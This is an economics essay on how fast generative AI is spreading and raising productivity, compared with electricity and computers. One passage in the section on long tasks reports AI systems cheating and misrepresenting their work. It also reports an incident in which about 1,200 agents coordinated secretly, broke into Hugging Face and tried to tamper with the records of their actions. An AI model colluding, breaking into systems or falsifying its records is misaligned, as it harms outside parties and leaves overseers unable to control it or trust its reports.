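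AI can do some of the checking too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even unreliable AI is very helpful for finding errors, and code editors now let programmers review AI's changes at different levels of detail. Frey thinks other professions will need audit trails, records of where each claim came from and agreed standards of care, and that these develop more slowly than new models. He cites a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-drafted text by traditional research. He also warns that firms may hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI can write first drafts, and then run short of people experienced enough to check them.

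Frey forecasts the size of AI's effect as well as its speed. He thinks the United States would be fortunate if AI matched even the short productivity boom that computers produced.

### Would AI speed up its own adoption?

Critics of the comparison with electricity have several reasons to expect shorter delays, and each applies to a different part of the process.

AI users need little new equipment. Electricity needed power stations, wires and motors, and a family that wanted the internet in the 1990s first had to buy a computer. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot today. This removes a delay, but probably saves less time than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house while they waited for computers to get cheaper. Suppose computers took ten years to become affordable, and people needed eight of those years to learn to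 use them well. Free computers would then have saved only two years. Physical work would still need machines, such as robots to move a factory's pallets.

AI might also do much of the work needed to put it to use. Second Thoughts suggests that it may adapt itself to the job, whereas employers had to rearrange jobs to suit earlier technologies. An AI system could write the code that connects it to a firm's databases, suggest a better process and answer employees' questions about it. Electric motors could do none of this, and some power companies had to supply the expertise. OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. If AI companies no longer needed to send engineers, that would be good evidence that AI can do this work itself.

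This would shorten the technical part of reorganisation considerably, but someone still has to work out what the firm wants. In Google's operating system project, for example, the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Factory owners also kept serviceable buildings long after engineers had shown what motors could do, so a lack of ideas was not the main thing that held factories back. Offices have less to scrap, so the argument for faster reorganisation is stronger for them.

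Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argues that even if AI helps to improve itself, its adoption won't necessarily speed itself up in the same way (quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement*, 2026). This is right about contracts, approvals and office politics, but too strong about software, because AI that is better at programming makes the next version cheaper to install.

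A system that could do a whole job might require less reorganisation than a tool that does part of it, because companies already know how to set up, manage and try out new employees. Kapoor and Narayanan are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements", because a company would still have to evaluate them carefully and fit them into the company's work. They wrote this in 2025, and they are probably right about the AI of that year.

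However, business owners could have a much stronger reason to adopt AI quickly than mill owners had to adopt electricity in 1895. Power was a tiny part of a factory's costs, whereas wages and other pay make up about 60 percent of national income. If AI could do an office job as well as the person who holds it, a firm could save a great deal without changing anything else.

Judging by radiology, AI may not spread through a profession as soon as it can do the main task. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular thing, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Another possibility is that hospitals and patients want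 a doctor to be responsible for the diagnosis, in which case better AI alone won't remove the delay.

New firms can also start without old processes. Second Thoughts describes a scenario in which start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, overtake more cautious competitors. Electrification partly supports this, because the best factory layouts went into new buildings. But a new kind of firm needs time to win customers from the old ones. If such firms started with 1 percent of an industry, they would take nearly six years to reach half if their share doubled every year, and more than eleven if it doubled every two years. They would also need a licence to open a hospital or a bank.

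### Delays that would carry over

Some delays depend on the technology, such as those caused by expensive equipment, unreliable early products and the work of connecting them to other systems. Electricity's record is a poor guide to how long these delays will last for AI, because AI needs different equipment and improves at a different rate. Delays that come from law, liability and agreement between organisations don't depend much on the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor say that users' habits change slowly but fairly predictably, and that institutions are much less predictable. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from not replacing it is enormous and obvious, and making the software cheaper to write would not have got it replaced.

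Kapoor and Narayanan made an exception in May 2026 for attackers who use AI to cause harm, writing that such attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. The same should be true of harmless users who need nobody's agreement, such as a freelance translator or someone writing software alone. They avoid most of the institutional delay, so their work could change as fast as AI improves.

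Trust in an AI system depends on institutions as well as the technology. To be 95 percent sure that a system makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in a thousand, a firm needs to see it handle about 3,000 cases in a row without one. A busy call centre might handle that many in a day, but a law firm that advises on ten mergers a year would need 300 years of its own cases. Firms could build up this record much faster by pooling their results, but someone would have to organise the pooling. Pew notes that no central body collected reports on how the sepsis program performed across hospitals.

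The forty years electricity took to spread are a poor guide to how long institutions might delay AI, even though institutional delay is the kind most likely to recur. Factory owners in 1910 hardly needed anyone's permission to put motors on their machines, and old buildings and equipment caused much of their delay. AI could take longer than electricity did to change hospitals and courts, where permission matters most, and much less time to change a software company.

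## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies, and has productivity risen?

Generative AI has reached workers faster than computers did. Whether it has also spread faster than the internet depends on the starting date used for each. Most people who use it at work use it for only a small part of their job. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the pickup seems to have other causes.

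### Workers

In November 2026 Esposito and Zhang, who work for the AI company micro1, compared several technologies at the same age. They count each technology's age from its first usable product, which they date to 1977 for personal computers, 1995 for the internet (when it opened to business) and 2019 for generative AI (when OpenAI released GPT-2). In American government surveys, 25 percent of employed adults used a computer at work seven years after the first product, and 46 percent did after 16 years. The internet reached 26 percent after five years and 42 percent after six. Generative AI reached 45 percent after seven years, about the internet's level at that age.

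The AI figure comes from a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, which asks those with jobs whether they use generative AI for work. The full series, published by Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, confirms the figure but shows an uneven rise. The share was 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 32.7 percent two quarters later, then rose by about 2.5 points a quarter to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. People who are paid to fill in online surveys may be keener on new software than most, but the survey's earlier estimates of ChatGPT use closely matched those of a survey that recruits people at random postal addresses and includes people without internet access.

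GPT-2 is a questionable starting point because it could continue a passage of text but hardly anyone used it for a job, whereas shops sold the personal computers of 1977 to the public. Esposito and Zhang also date each technology's technical breakthrough and the product that made it standard, such as the IBM PC or ChatGPT. The table uses their dates to show how long each technology took to reach 42 to 46 percent of workers. They give no separate dates for the internet, so the table uses 1969, when its predecessor network started, for the breakthrough and repeats 1995 for the standard product.

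| Counted from | Computers | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical breakthrough | 22 years (from 1971) | 32 years (from 1969) | 13½ years (from 2012) |
| First usable product | 16 years (from 1977) | 6 years (from 1995) | 7 years (from 2019) |
| Mass-market standard | 12 years (from 1981) | 6 years (from 1995) | 3½ years (from 2022) |

Generative AI spread faster than computers in every row, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.4. It spread slightly slower than the internet if the count starts with GPT-2, and much faster on the other two counts. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) says that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five, and calls this speed unprecedented. That holds if the count starts with ChatGPT, which is a reasonable starting point for a product that ordinary workers could use.

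Forecasters who expect AI to spread as slowly as computers have already underestimated the number of users. But growth in users was the easiest part of AI's spread to speed up, because people needed so little new equipment.

### Firms

The Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American employers whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they used it to produce goods or services, and by October 2025 the share was 10 percent. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, and the share was 17 percent. By October 2026 it was 24 percent.

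Joining the two series gives a more than sixfold rise in business use over three years. If the new question simply draws 1.7 times as many positive answers as the old one, the true rise was closer to fourfold. It is also unclear whether adoption is speeding up. In Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, the old measure grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. The new one grew by about 40 percent in eleven months, but from a higher base, so the increase represented more firms.

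Other surveys give far higher numbers. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises one by three central banks and an Australian university, in which 69 percent of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries said their firms used AI. Much of the difference is probably due to firm size, because most American employers have only a few staff and the Census Bureau's figure gives a plumber with two assistants the same weight as a bank. Firm size, along with employees using chatbots without telling their employers, also helps explain why 45 percent of workers use AI but only 24 percent of firms do.

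Esposito and Zhang note that 24 percent is close to the share of workers who used computers seven years after the first personal computers. But the 24 percent is a share of firms, and in the same survey of workers, AI is already well ahead of computers. Their comparison includes no equivalent survey of firms' computer use, so it is still unclear whether firms have adopted AI faster than computers.

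### How much of the work

Surveys can count someone as a user who asked a chatbot to polish one email last month. According to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 24 percent of people who use AI at work used it every day in the previous week, 46 percent on some days, and 30 percent not at all. If those proportions hold for the 45 percent in the Bick survey, about a third of American workers use AI in a given week. Gallup asked a different question and found similar rates, with 52 percent of employees using AI in their role, 30 percent at least a few times a week, and 15 percent daily (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, 2026).

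Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed almost 14,000 workers in all about individual tasks, in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in his or her occupation and asked which ones the worker did and which of those involved generative AI.

They call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but the share is above 70 percent in only one in six. Among tasks, the share of workers using AI is above 20 percent in two out of five and above 70 percent in none.

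This suggests that what AI can do isn't the only limit on its use. Acemoglu, and Korinek and colleagues, rely for their forecasts on ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, but these ratings are only a rough guide to where people use it. Several such ratings each explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the ratings imply, perhaps because they have less technical skill or because their employers have rules about private data.

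Bick and colleagues also found that people who use AI for one task tend to take it up for others, and that experienced users use it for more tasks. They suggest that workers have to spend time learning to use AI before they benefit from it, and then apply it more widely. If so, workers will use AI for more tasks even if the models don't improve. Another explanation is that some people are keener on new tools, in which case the remaining workers may never use AI as much.

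In the same survey, people who used AI in the previous week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Based on their answers, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that AI saved 1.6 percent of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2 percent in early 2026. Census Bureau data give a similar figure. Among people who had used AI in the previous week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour, 31 percent one to two hours, 15 percent three to four hours, and another 15 percent more than four. If the last group saved six hours on average and everyone else saved the middle of their range, users saved about two hours a week on average. With a third of workers using AI each week, that is a little under 2 percent of all work hours.

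This is already more than Acemoglu expected. His inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2 percent of the economy's labour costs within ten years (27 percent of the labour cost of 4.6 percent of tasks). He may have been too cautious, but people probably overestimate the time they save. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives, found that measured productivity gains are smaller than the gains executives perceive. Time saved also adds nothing to output if people spend it on longer breaks.

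The time saved per user is less encouraging because it barely rose. In early 2025, 32.7 percent of workers used AI and saved 1.6 percent of all hours, or about 4.9 percent of their own. A year later, 43.4 percent used it and saved 2.2 percent of all hours, or about 5.0 percent of their own. The models improved a great deal over that year, but the average user reported saving the same two hours a week. New users may save less than experienced ones, which would lower the average and hide some growth in savings among early users.

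AI also looks less exceptional beside earlier technologies when measured by depth of use. Eight years after their first usable products, electric motors supplied about a tenth of factory power, and computers supplied about 5 percent of the services of business equipment. Generative AI assisted with about 3 percent of work hours in 2024, five years after GPT-2, and that share has risen since, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. These measures differ too much to rank the technologies exactly, but they give no reason to think that AI has entered work more deeply than electricity or computers had at the same age.

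### What customers pay

Surveys of workers can miss AI that runs inside a firm's software. If an insurer's software sends every claim to an AI model and acts on the answer, employees may not think of this as using AI, and none will report the hours saved. Appel and colleagues studied how firms use Anthropic's model, Claude, when they connect it to their own software. In 77 percent of cases Claude did the whole task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of conversations in Anthropic's chat app. This kind of use comes closest to replacing people, so it matters most to the argument that AI differs from the computer.

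Anthropic filed for a public share sale in October 2026. According to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025. Auditors check the yearly accounts in such a filing but usually not the half-year ones, so the 2026 figure is probably unaudited. It is still better evidence than the annualised "run rates" that AI companies announce, which multiply a recent month's sales by twelve.

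Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who use AI rose by less than a third. Anthropic may have taken some customers from its competitors, but much of the growth must come from customers who use a lot more AI than they did a year earlier. According to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), the number of customers who spent at least $100,000 in a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, and about 250 spent at least $10 million.

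Spending per customer is rising quickly while the time saved per worker is flat. One possible explanation is that heavy use is concentrated in a few kinds of firm, such as software companies whose programmers have AI agents running for hours. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Another is that firms are automating work that no employee would report. A third is that firms are paying much more for use that saves little time. Revenue alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

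Spending is still small for most large companies. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of the 500 largest American companies spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. For a company with 20,000 employees, $100,000 a year is $5 per employee. Many companies spend far more than this minimum, but the number of customers is a poor measure of how heavily they use AI.

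Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, doubled to give a yearly figure, is about a tenth of one percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. If every dollar of revenue saved customers three dollars, they would save about 0.3 percent of GDP. That is too little to stand out in the national statistics, even though other developers' sales would add to it. But Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year. If it grew at a quarter of that pace, 3.5-fold a year, for two more years, it would be about twelve times as large.

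Investment is much larger, but it reflects what companies expect from AI. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimates that the American AI industry would need about $3.55 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to earn 10 percent on its investment, according to the Indian Express. Railway companies and internet start-ups also raised enormous sums, and many of their investors lost their money, though the tracks and cables stayed in use.

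### Output per hour

American output per hour, excluding farms, was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, almost entirely because of higher output, as hours worked rose by only 0.1 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019.

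The extra 0.7 points a year is about what computers added in the late 1990s, so it would be a large effect if AI had caused it. But four Federal Reserve economists, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than the spread of generative AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, three years into the faster period. The economists also find that most firms use AI little or not at all, though they think large and lasting productivity gains are likely.

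The survey of time saved gives a rough check on their conclusion. Hours saved rose by about 0.5 percent of all work hours between early 2025 and early 2026. If workers reported accurately and spent all of that time producing more, output per hour would have risen by about 0.3 percent, given that labour earns about 60 percent of income. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, one point above the average for 2005–2022. AI at work could therefore explain at most about a third of the difference. Automation that no worker reports would add to this, but its size is unknown.

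Output per hour also rises when businesses work their staff and machines harder, as they do when orders are strong. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series is meant to remove this effect. Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.0 percent in the year to mid-2026. The series attributes about 1.5 points of that to more intensive use of people and machines, and about 0.9 points to more equipment per hour and a better-qualified workforce. The remainder, which should include any improvement in technology, is minus 0.4 points.

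The negative figure doesn't show that AI made the economy less efficient. Economists have to infer how hard people work from other data, so a single year of this series is noisy. In May, Frey cited a figure of 0.2 percent from the same source as evidence that nothing big was happening, and three months later the number was below zero. The August update also came before the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent at an annual rate. If nothing else changed, that revision would raise the yearly figure by almost 0.2 points, leaving it slightly negative. The J-curve could also make efficiency look worse than it is if firms are putting a lot of unrecorded effort into learning to use AI, but that effort is probably still small because most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

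### Pay, hours and jobs

Data on individual workers can reveal effects that are too small to see in national totals. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish administrative records to follow the pay and working hours of people who had taken up AI. According to Esposito and Zhang's summary of the 2025 results, the pair found no effect on either and could rule out changes of more than 2 percent two years after adoption.

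The study is good evidence that AI chatbots hadn't transformed their users' jobs, but it is weaker evidence about productivity, because an employee who works 5 percent faster doesn't automatically earn more or go home earlier, and the employer may keep the gain. The study also covers the chatbots of the first years after ChatGPT, and two years is a short time by the standards of earlier technologies.

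Esposito and Zhang studied AI's effects on American jobs. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that existed before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 14.7 percent of 2019 employment in industries highly exposed to language models, and 12.5 percent in industries with low exposure. The difference is within the margin of error, and overall, new workplaces added more jobs than the older ones lost.

Esposito and Zhang then used an economic model to work out what these figures can rule out. In the model, AI becomes 50 percent more efficient in its use of computing power, and firms need time to sell the extra output. If the whole improvement arrived at once, paid hours would fall by 4.6 percent. If it arrived over seven years, hours would never fall by more than about 0.2 percent. Payrolls show nothing like a 4.6 percent drop, so the data rule out a sudden change of that size. But a fall of 0.2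 percent would be too small to detect in payroll data, and Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that payrolls would look the same if AI had no effect at all.

Effects are clearer in some narrower groups. In August 2026 results reported by The Indian Express, Stanford researchers found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower in jobs exposed to AI, such as accounting, than in jobs that are hard for AI to do. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which the number of new firms rose by 10 to 20 percent more in industries where AI helps most with starting a business. If these results hold up, AI is already changing who gets hired and who starts a company. But neither hiring nor the number of new firms is a measure of output, and reduced hiring of young accountants may reflect what employers expect AI to do as much as what it does now.

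### The case that gains are already visible

The best argument for an early boom comes from the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026). Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster used a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of high and low productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, they estimated a 57 percent chance that the economy is now in a high-growth period based on output per hour, but only a 21 percent chance based on total factor productivity (TFP).

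The model gave a similarly uncertain result early in the 1990s computer boom. When Abdelrahman and Foerster ran it on data only up to 1997, after the boom had begun, output per hour again gave a stronger signal than TFP. In both periods companies were investing heavily in new equipment, which raises output per hour before it raises efficiency. Early figures made the 1990s boom look even less certain than the revised ones do now, and recent revisions have also been upward. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026), a British research body's review of the American figures, says the current trend will rival the boom of 1997 to 2005 if it continues.

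Economists chose 1996 for comparison because they know a boom followed, so the comparison has the same weakness as the list of general-purpose technologies. Judging a mixed signal also requires knowing how often similar signals appeared and then faded, and Abdelrahman and Foerster don't count those cases. Their data end in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 the adjusted TFP series fell at an annual rate of more than 2 percent. Running the model again today would probably give a TFP probability below 21 percent.

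Even if the boom is real, AI might have contributed only through investment. Building and running data centres raises output per hour in much the same way as any other capital investment, so measured productivity would rise before most firms had got anything useful out of AI. In a July 2026 note, the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore suggests watching whether AI's effects stay concentrated in investment or begin to appear in the labour market and in productivity across the economy. It finds limited signs of a broad transformation so far.

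### What the data can decide

How soon the statistics could confirm an effect depends mostly on its size. Annual productivity growth goes up and down for all sorts of reasons. Suppose these swings have a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, which is roughly typical for the United States. Then a lasting increase of $\delta$ points stands out from the noise after about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2 \times 1.2}{\delta}\right)^2 \text{ years}$$

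An increase of 0.4 points in productivity growth, the gain in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, would take 36 years to confirm. A one-point increase would take about six years, and the 3.4-point increase in their substantial scenario would be clear within a year. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

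The statistics therefore already rule out that AI is now adding several points a year to American growth, but they can't distinguish an effect of half a point from none. They are nearly useless for choosing between the two camps at present, because both expected small effects by 2026. Computers took 18 years from the first usable product to produce their boom, and electricity took 24. AI is seven years old by the same count. People who expect very cheap general cognition to break this pattern can explain the small effects by pointing out that it doesn't exist yet. The figures are also consistent with AI never mattering much.

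The time saved per user should show sooner which camp is right. Users now save about 5 percent of their working hours, or two hours a week. If every American worker used AI as today's users do, and turned all the saved time into output, the total gain would be about 3 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 0.3 points a year, well below what computers added at their peak. The real figure would probably be lower, because the people who gain most from AI are likely to have started already. More users alone can't take AI's contribution outside the range of earlier technologies. Each user would also have to save far more than two hours a week, or firms would have to have AI do a lot of work without employees.

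## What could change once cognition is cheap and reliable enough to replace people?

People who expect a break with history are thinking of AI that can do a job without an employee. Steam engines, electric motors and computers raised output per worker, but the number of workers grew slowly because it depended on births, immigration and retirement age. If AI could fully replace a worker, a firm could add labor by paying for more AI, as it does with machines.

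### Workers that firms can build

A standard growth model shows why this would matter. Suppose output depends on capital and labour like this:

$$Y = A\,K^{0.4}\,L^{0.6}$$

If labour earns 60 percent of income, doubling an economy's machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by only 32 percent, because each machine has fewer people to run it. Doubling the workers too would double output. Investment can add machines but not people, so it can't keep raising output per worker on its own, and lasting growth has to come from better technology. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that output per worker eventually grows at the rate of technological progress divided by labour's share of income. With the same 60 percent share, technological progress of 1.2 percent a year gives growth of 2 percent, the American trend since 1870.

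Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage of an automation that began with machines like the spinning jenny. In their model, capital takes over some tasks completely and people do the rest. As long as people still do tasks that the economy can't do without, labour stays scarce and holds growth down, which lets them reconcile two centuries of automation with steady growth. Once capital can do every task, output is simply $A \times K$, and growth becomes

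$$g_Y = g_A + iA - \delta$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of technology, $i$ is the share of income the economy invests and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of its income, 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and technology improves by 1 percent a year. Growth is then 6 percent, and 5 of those points come from simply building more capital. Growth also keeps rising, because better technology lets each dollar of capital pay for more new capital. It reaches 16 percent once technology has doubled, but at 1 percent a year that takes 70 years. Growth can speed up for ever and still do so slowly.

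Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to become explosive. They assumed no technological progress at all and let investment buy AI workers as well as machines. Growth then passes 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$$\$150{,}000 \times i^{10/7}$$

According to one analysis, explosive growth in an economy that invests 20 percent of its income requires AI workers at about $15,000 each. The same analysis also put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a best guess at how much computing the human brain does. That guess is very uncertain, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. If the brain does ten times as much computing as that, an AI worker costs $150,000, and explosive growth looks unlikely at that price, according to the analysis.

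In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, growth rises gradually as the cost falls, with no jump at $15,000. Before allowing for wear and tear, it is 6 percent a year at $150,000, about 10 percent at $75,000 and 30 percent at $15,000. They ignored wear and tear because it is small beside growth of 30 percent, but it matters at lower rates. If AI workers and machines lost a tenth of their value every year, growth would be 20 percent at $15,000 and zero at about $72,000. Above that threshold, investment couldn't even replace what wore out, and growth would depend on technology again, as it does now. Just below it, growth would still be close to zero, so the economy would leave its historical range only as the cost fell much further.

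Erdil and Besiroglu don't strongly endorse this calculation. It leaves out robots, and the industrial machines that weld car parts cost around $100,000 each. It also ignores how a rush to buy AI workers would affect chip prices. They also question whether adding AI workers would keep raising the income of a fixed number of people, since a country with twice as many people and machines makes twice as much but each person is no richer. They answer that output could grow a lot without new inventions, because bringing everyone up to the standard of living of their country's wealthiest residents would multiply it many times over. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

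Both models assume that machines replace manual workers too, which would take more than very cheap general cognition. In a review of many such models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. The effect on growth then depends on how close AI gets to full automation. The models are of little help in judging that, because most of them assume full automation from the start.

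In practice, AI would gradually become cheap and reliable enough to replace people, as checking its work became cheaper or as it managed longer tasks, took over more kinds of work or sped up research. People who expect a break from past technologies often predict a threshold effect, in which economic impact changes disproportionately once capability, reliability or cost passes a certain point. The impact could jump suddenly, or it could grow steeply, with each improvement adding more than the one before.

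### The cost of checking

Frey's verification tax can also be measured in dollars. Suppose a person paid $40 an hour takes an hour to do a task. With AI, the firm pays $2 for the AI's work and $20 for half an hour of checking, so the task costs $22. If the AI's price then falls a hundredfold, to 2 cents, the task still costs $20.02. If the firm instead cuts the checking to three minutes and still pays $2 for the AI, the task costs $4.

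| Checking per task | Cost with AI at $2 | Cost with AI at 2 cents | Tasks one person can check in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $22.00 | $20.02 | 2 |
| 15 minutes | $12.00 | $10.02 | 4 |
| 3 minutes | $4.00 | $2.02 | 20 |
| None | $2.00 | $0.02 | no limit |

Esposito and Zhang build their model of automation on the same comparison. A firm gives a task to AI when computing, including any retries, plus people's time for review and correction costs less than doing the task by hand. In the example, that happens once checking takes less than 57 minutes. Just below that threshold, the firm saves almost nothing by switching, but the saving grows steadily with each further minute cut from checking.

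The number of tasks one person can handle doubles each time checking time halves, whether from 30 minutes to 15 or from two minutes to one. When checking time is already near zero, small improvements in trust therefore have very large effects on output per worker. The price of AI also starts to matter only at that point. If a person checks each task for half an hour, it hardly matters whether the AI costs $2 or 2 cents, but without checking, the cheaper AI makes the task a hundred times cheaper. A firm could gain little from years of falling AI prices and then a great deal from one more improvement in reliability.

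The history of computers is a reason not to expect much from cheap cognition alone. Aghion and colleagues find that the fastest computer of 2016 performed about 100 billion times as many operations per second as Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943. Arithmetic became almost free, but economic growth did not speed up.

The whole economy would see a jump only if many tasks stopped needing human checks at about the same time. Some work will need checking for years longer than other work, which will spread out the change. But thousands of firms use the same few models, so one release could reduce checking at many of them within months. Electric motors could not spread that quickly because someone had to install each one. I therefore expect rapid but continuous change in office work, with small jumps in particular jobs.

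AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The trend in AI's price depends on whether people count the price per token or the cost of a fixed ability, which has fallen fast. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that between 2019 and 2026 better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold, halving it roughly every nine months. Chips have improved more slowly. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years.

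But customers move to newer models, which reason at length, and to agents that read files, try things and check their own work, all of which uses more tokens. Suppose the price per token falls by 90 percent but the new model uses 20 times as many tokens on a task. The price of a finished task then doubles, from $2 to $4. The customer may still save money. If the extra reasoning cuts the time a person spends checking the work from 30 minutes to three, at $40 an hour, the total cost falls from $22 to $6. AI can therefore get closer to replacing people while the price per finished task rises, and a falling price per token is weak evidence that it is getting closer. To settle the matter, we would need the cost of a finished task with people's time included. The $916.92 that Google gave as the cost of its operating system presumably leaves out the time of the people who wrote the very long prompt.

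### Long tasks

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time is much more reliable on a task with many steps than one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, because one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a task with $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Success at each step | 20-step task | 200-step task | Longest task it finishes half the time |
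|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | almost never | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | about 690 steps |

When AI's error rate per step falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, it goes from usually failing at a 20-step task to usually succeeding. For a manager who cares only about that task, this is a jump. The change across the economy is smoother because tasks vary in length, and cutting the error rate to a tenth lets AI do tasks about ten times as long.

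The formula holds only if mistakes are independent and nobody repairs them. An AI system that notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes raises its success rate per step from 95 to 99.5 percent, and its success rate on the 20-step task from 36 to 90 percent. A system could therefore improve much faster by learning to catch its own errors than by learning to make fewer of them. But some failures come from misunderstanding the request at the start, and the result can then be useless even if every later step is perfect.

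Reliability also matters much less where failure is easy to see. Suppose the AI costs $2 per attempt and a program can test the result for free, as is often possible with code. A system that succeeds 36 percent of the time needs 2.8 attempts on average, so a good result costs less than $6. If a person has to spend half an hour checking each attempt, a good result costs about $61, more than the $40 it costs to do the task by hand. With that checking, AI breaks even at a 55 percent success rate, and at 82 percent a good result costs $27. The same model can therefore save money on programming but lose money on legal work, which may be part of the reason AI has spread so unevenly between jobs.

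The best systems have improved quickly on this measure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that AI can now finish research and engineering tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 it could do only tasks that took seconds. These tasks are in AI development, which suits AI unusually well because the work is digital and the results are often easy to measure.

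AI systems still need people to step in. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat, misrepresent what they have done or fail to finish. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Misrepresentation is the worst of these faults for a firm that wants to stop checking, because the firm can't rely on the AI's own account of its work. In one incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated on a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Agents like these may finish long tasks, but an employer would still want someone to watch them.

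### The share of tasks

How much output rises also depends on how many tasks AI takes over. Suppose people do all the tasks in an economy at first, and AI then does a share $s$ of them for free, while the workers who used to do them move to the rest. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so that scarce tasks hold back the others to a moderate degree, output per worker is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)^2}$$

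If AI takes over 50 percent of tasks and the displaced workers move to the rest, each remaining task gets twice as many people. If the economy needed every task in fixed proportions, output would double. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the economy can also substitute more of the free automated work for some of the scarce human work, which doubles output again, to four times its original level.

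| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker, fixed proportions | Output per worker, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Automating the first 10 percent of tasks raises output by 23 percent, while going from 80 to 90 percent quadruples it. Output rises very steeply but doesn't jump at any point short of complete automation. The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu, who use this formula for their 100-fold example, cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for how easily the American economy replaces labour with capital, though that may not be the right range for tasks. Over that range, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by anything from 3.5 to about 200, so any single figure deserves little weight.

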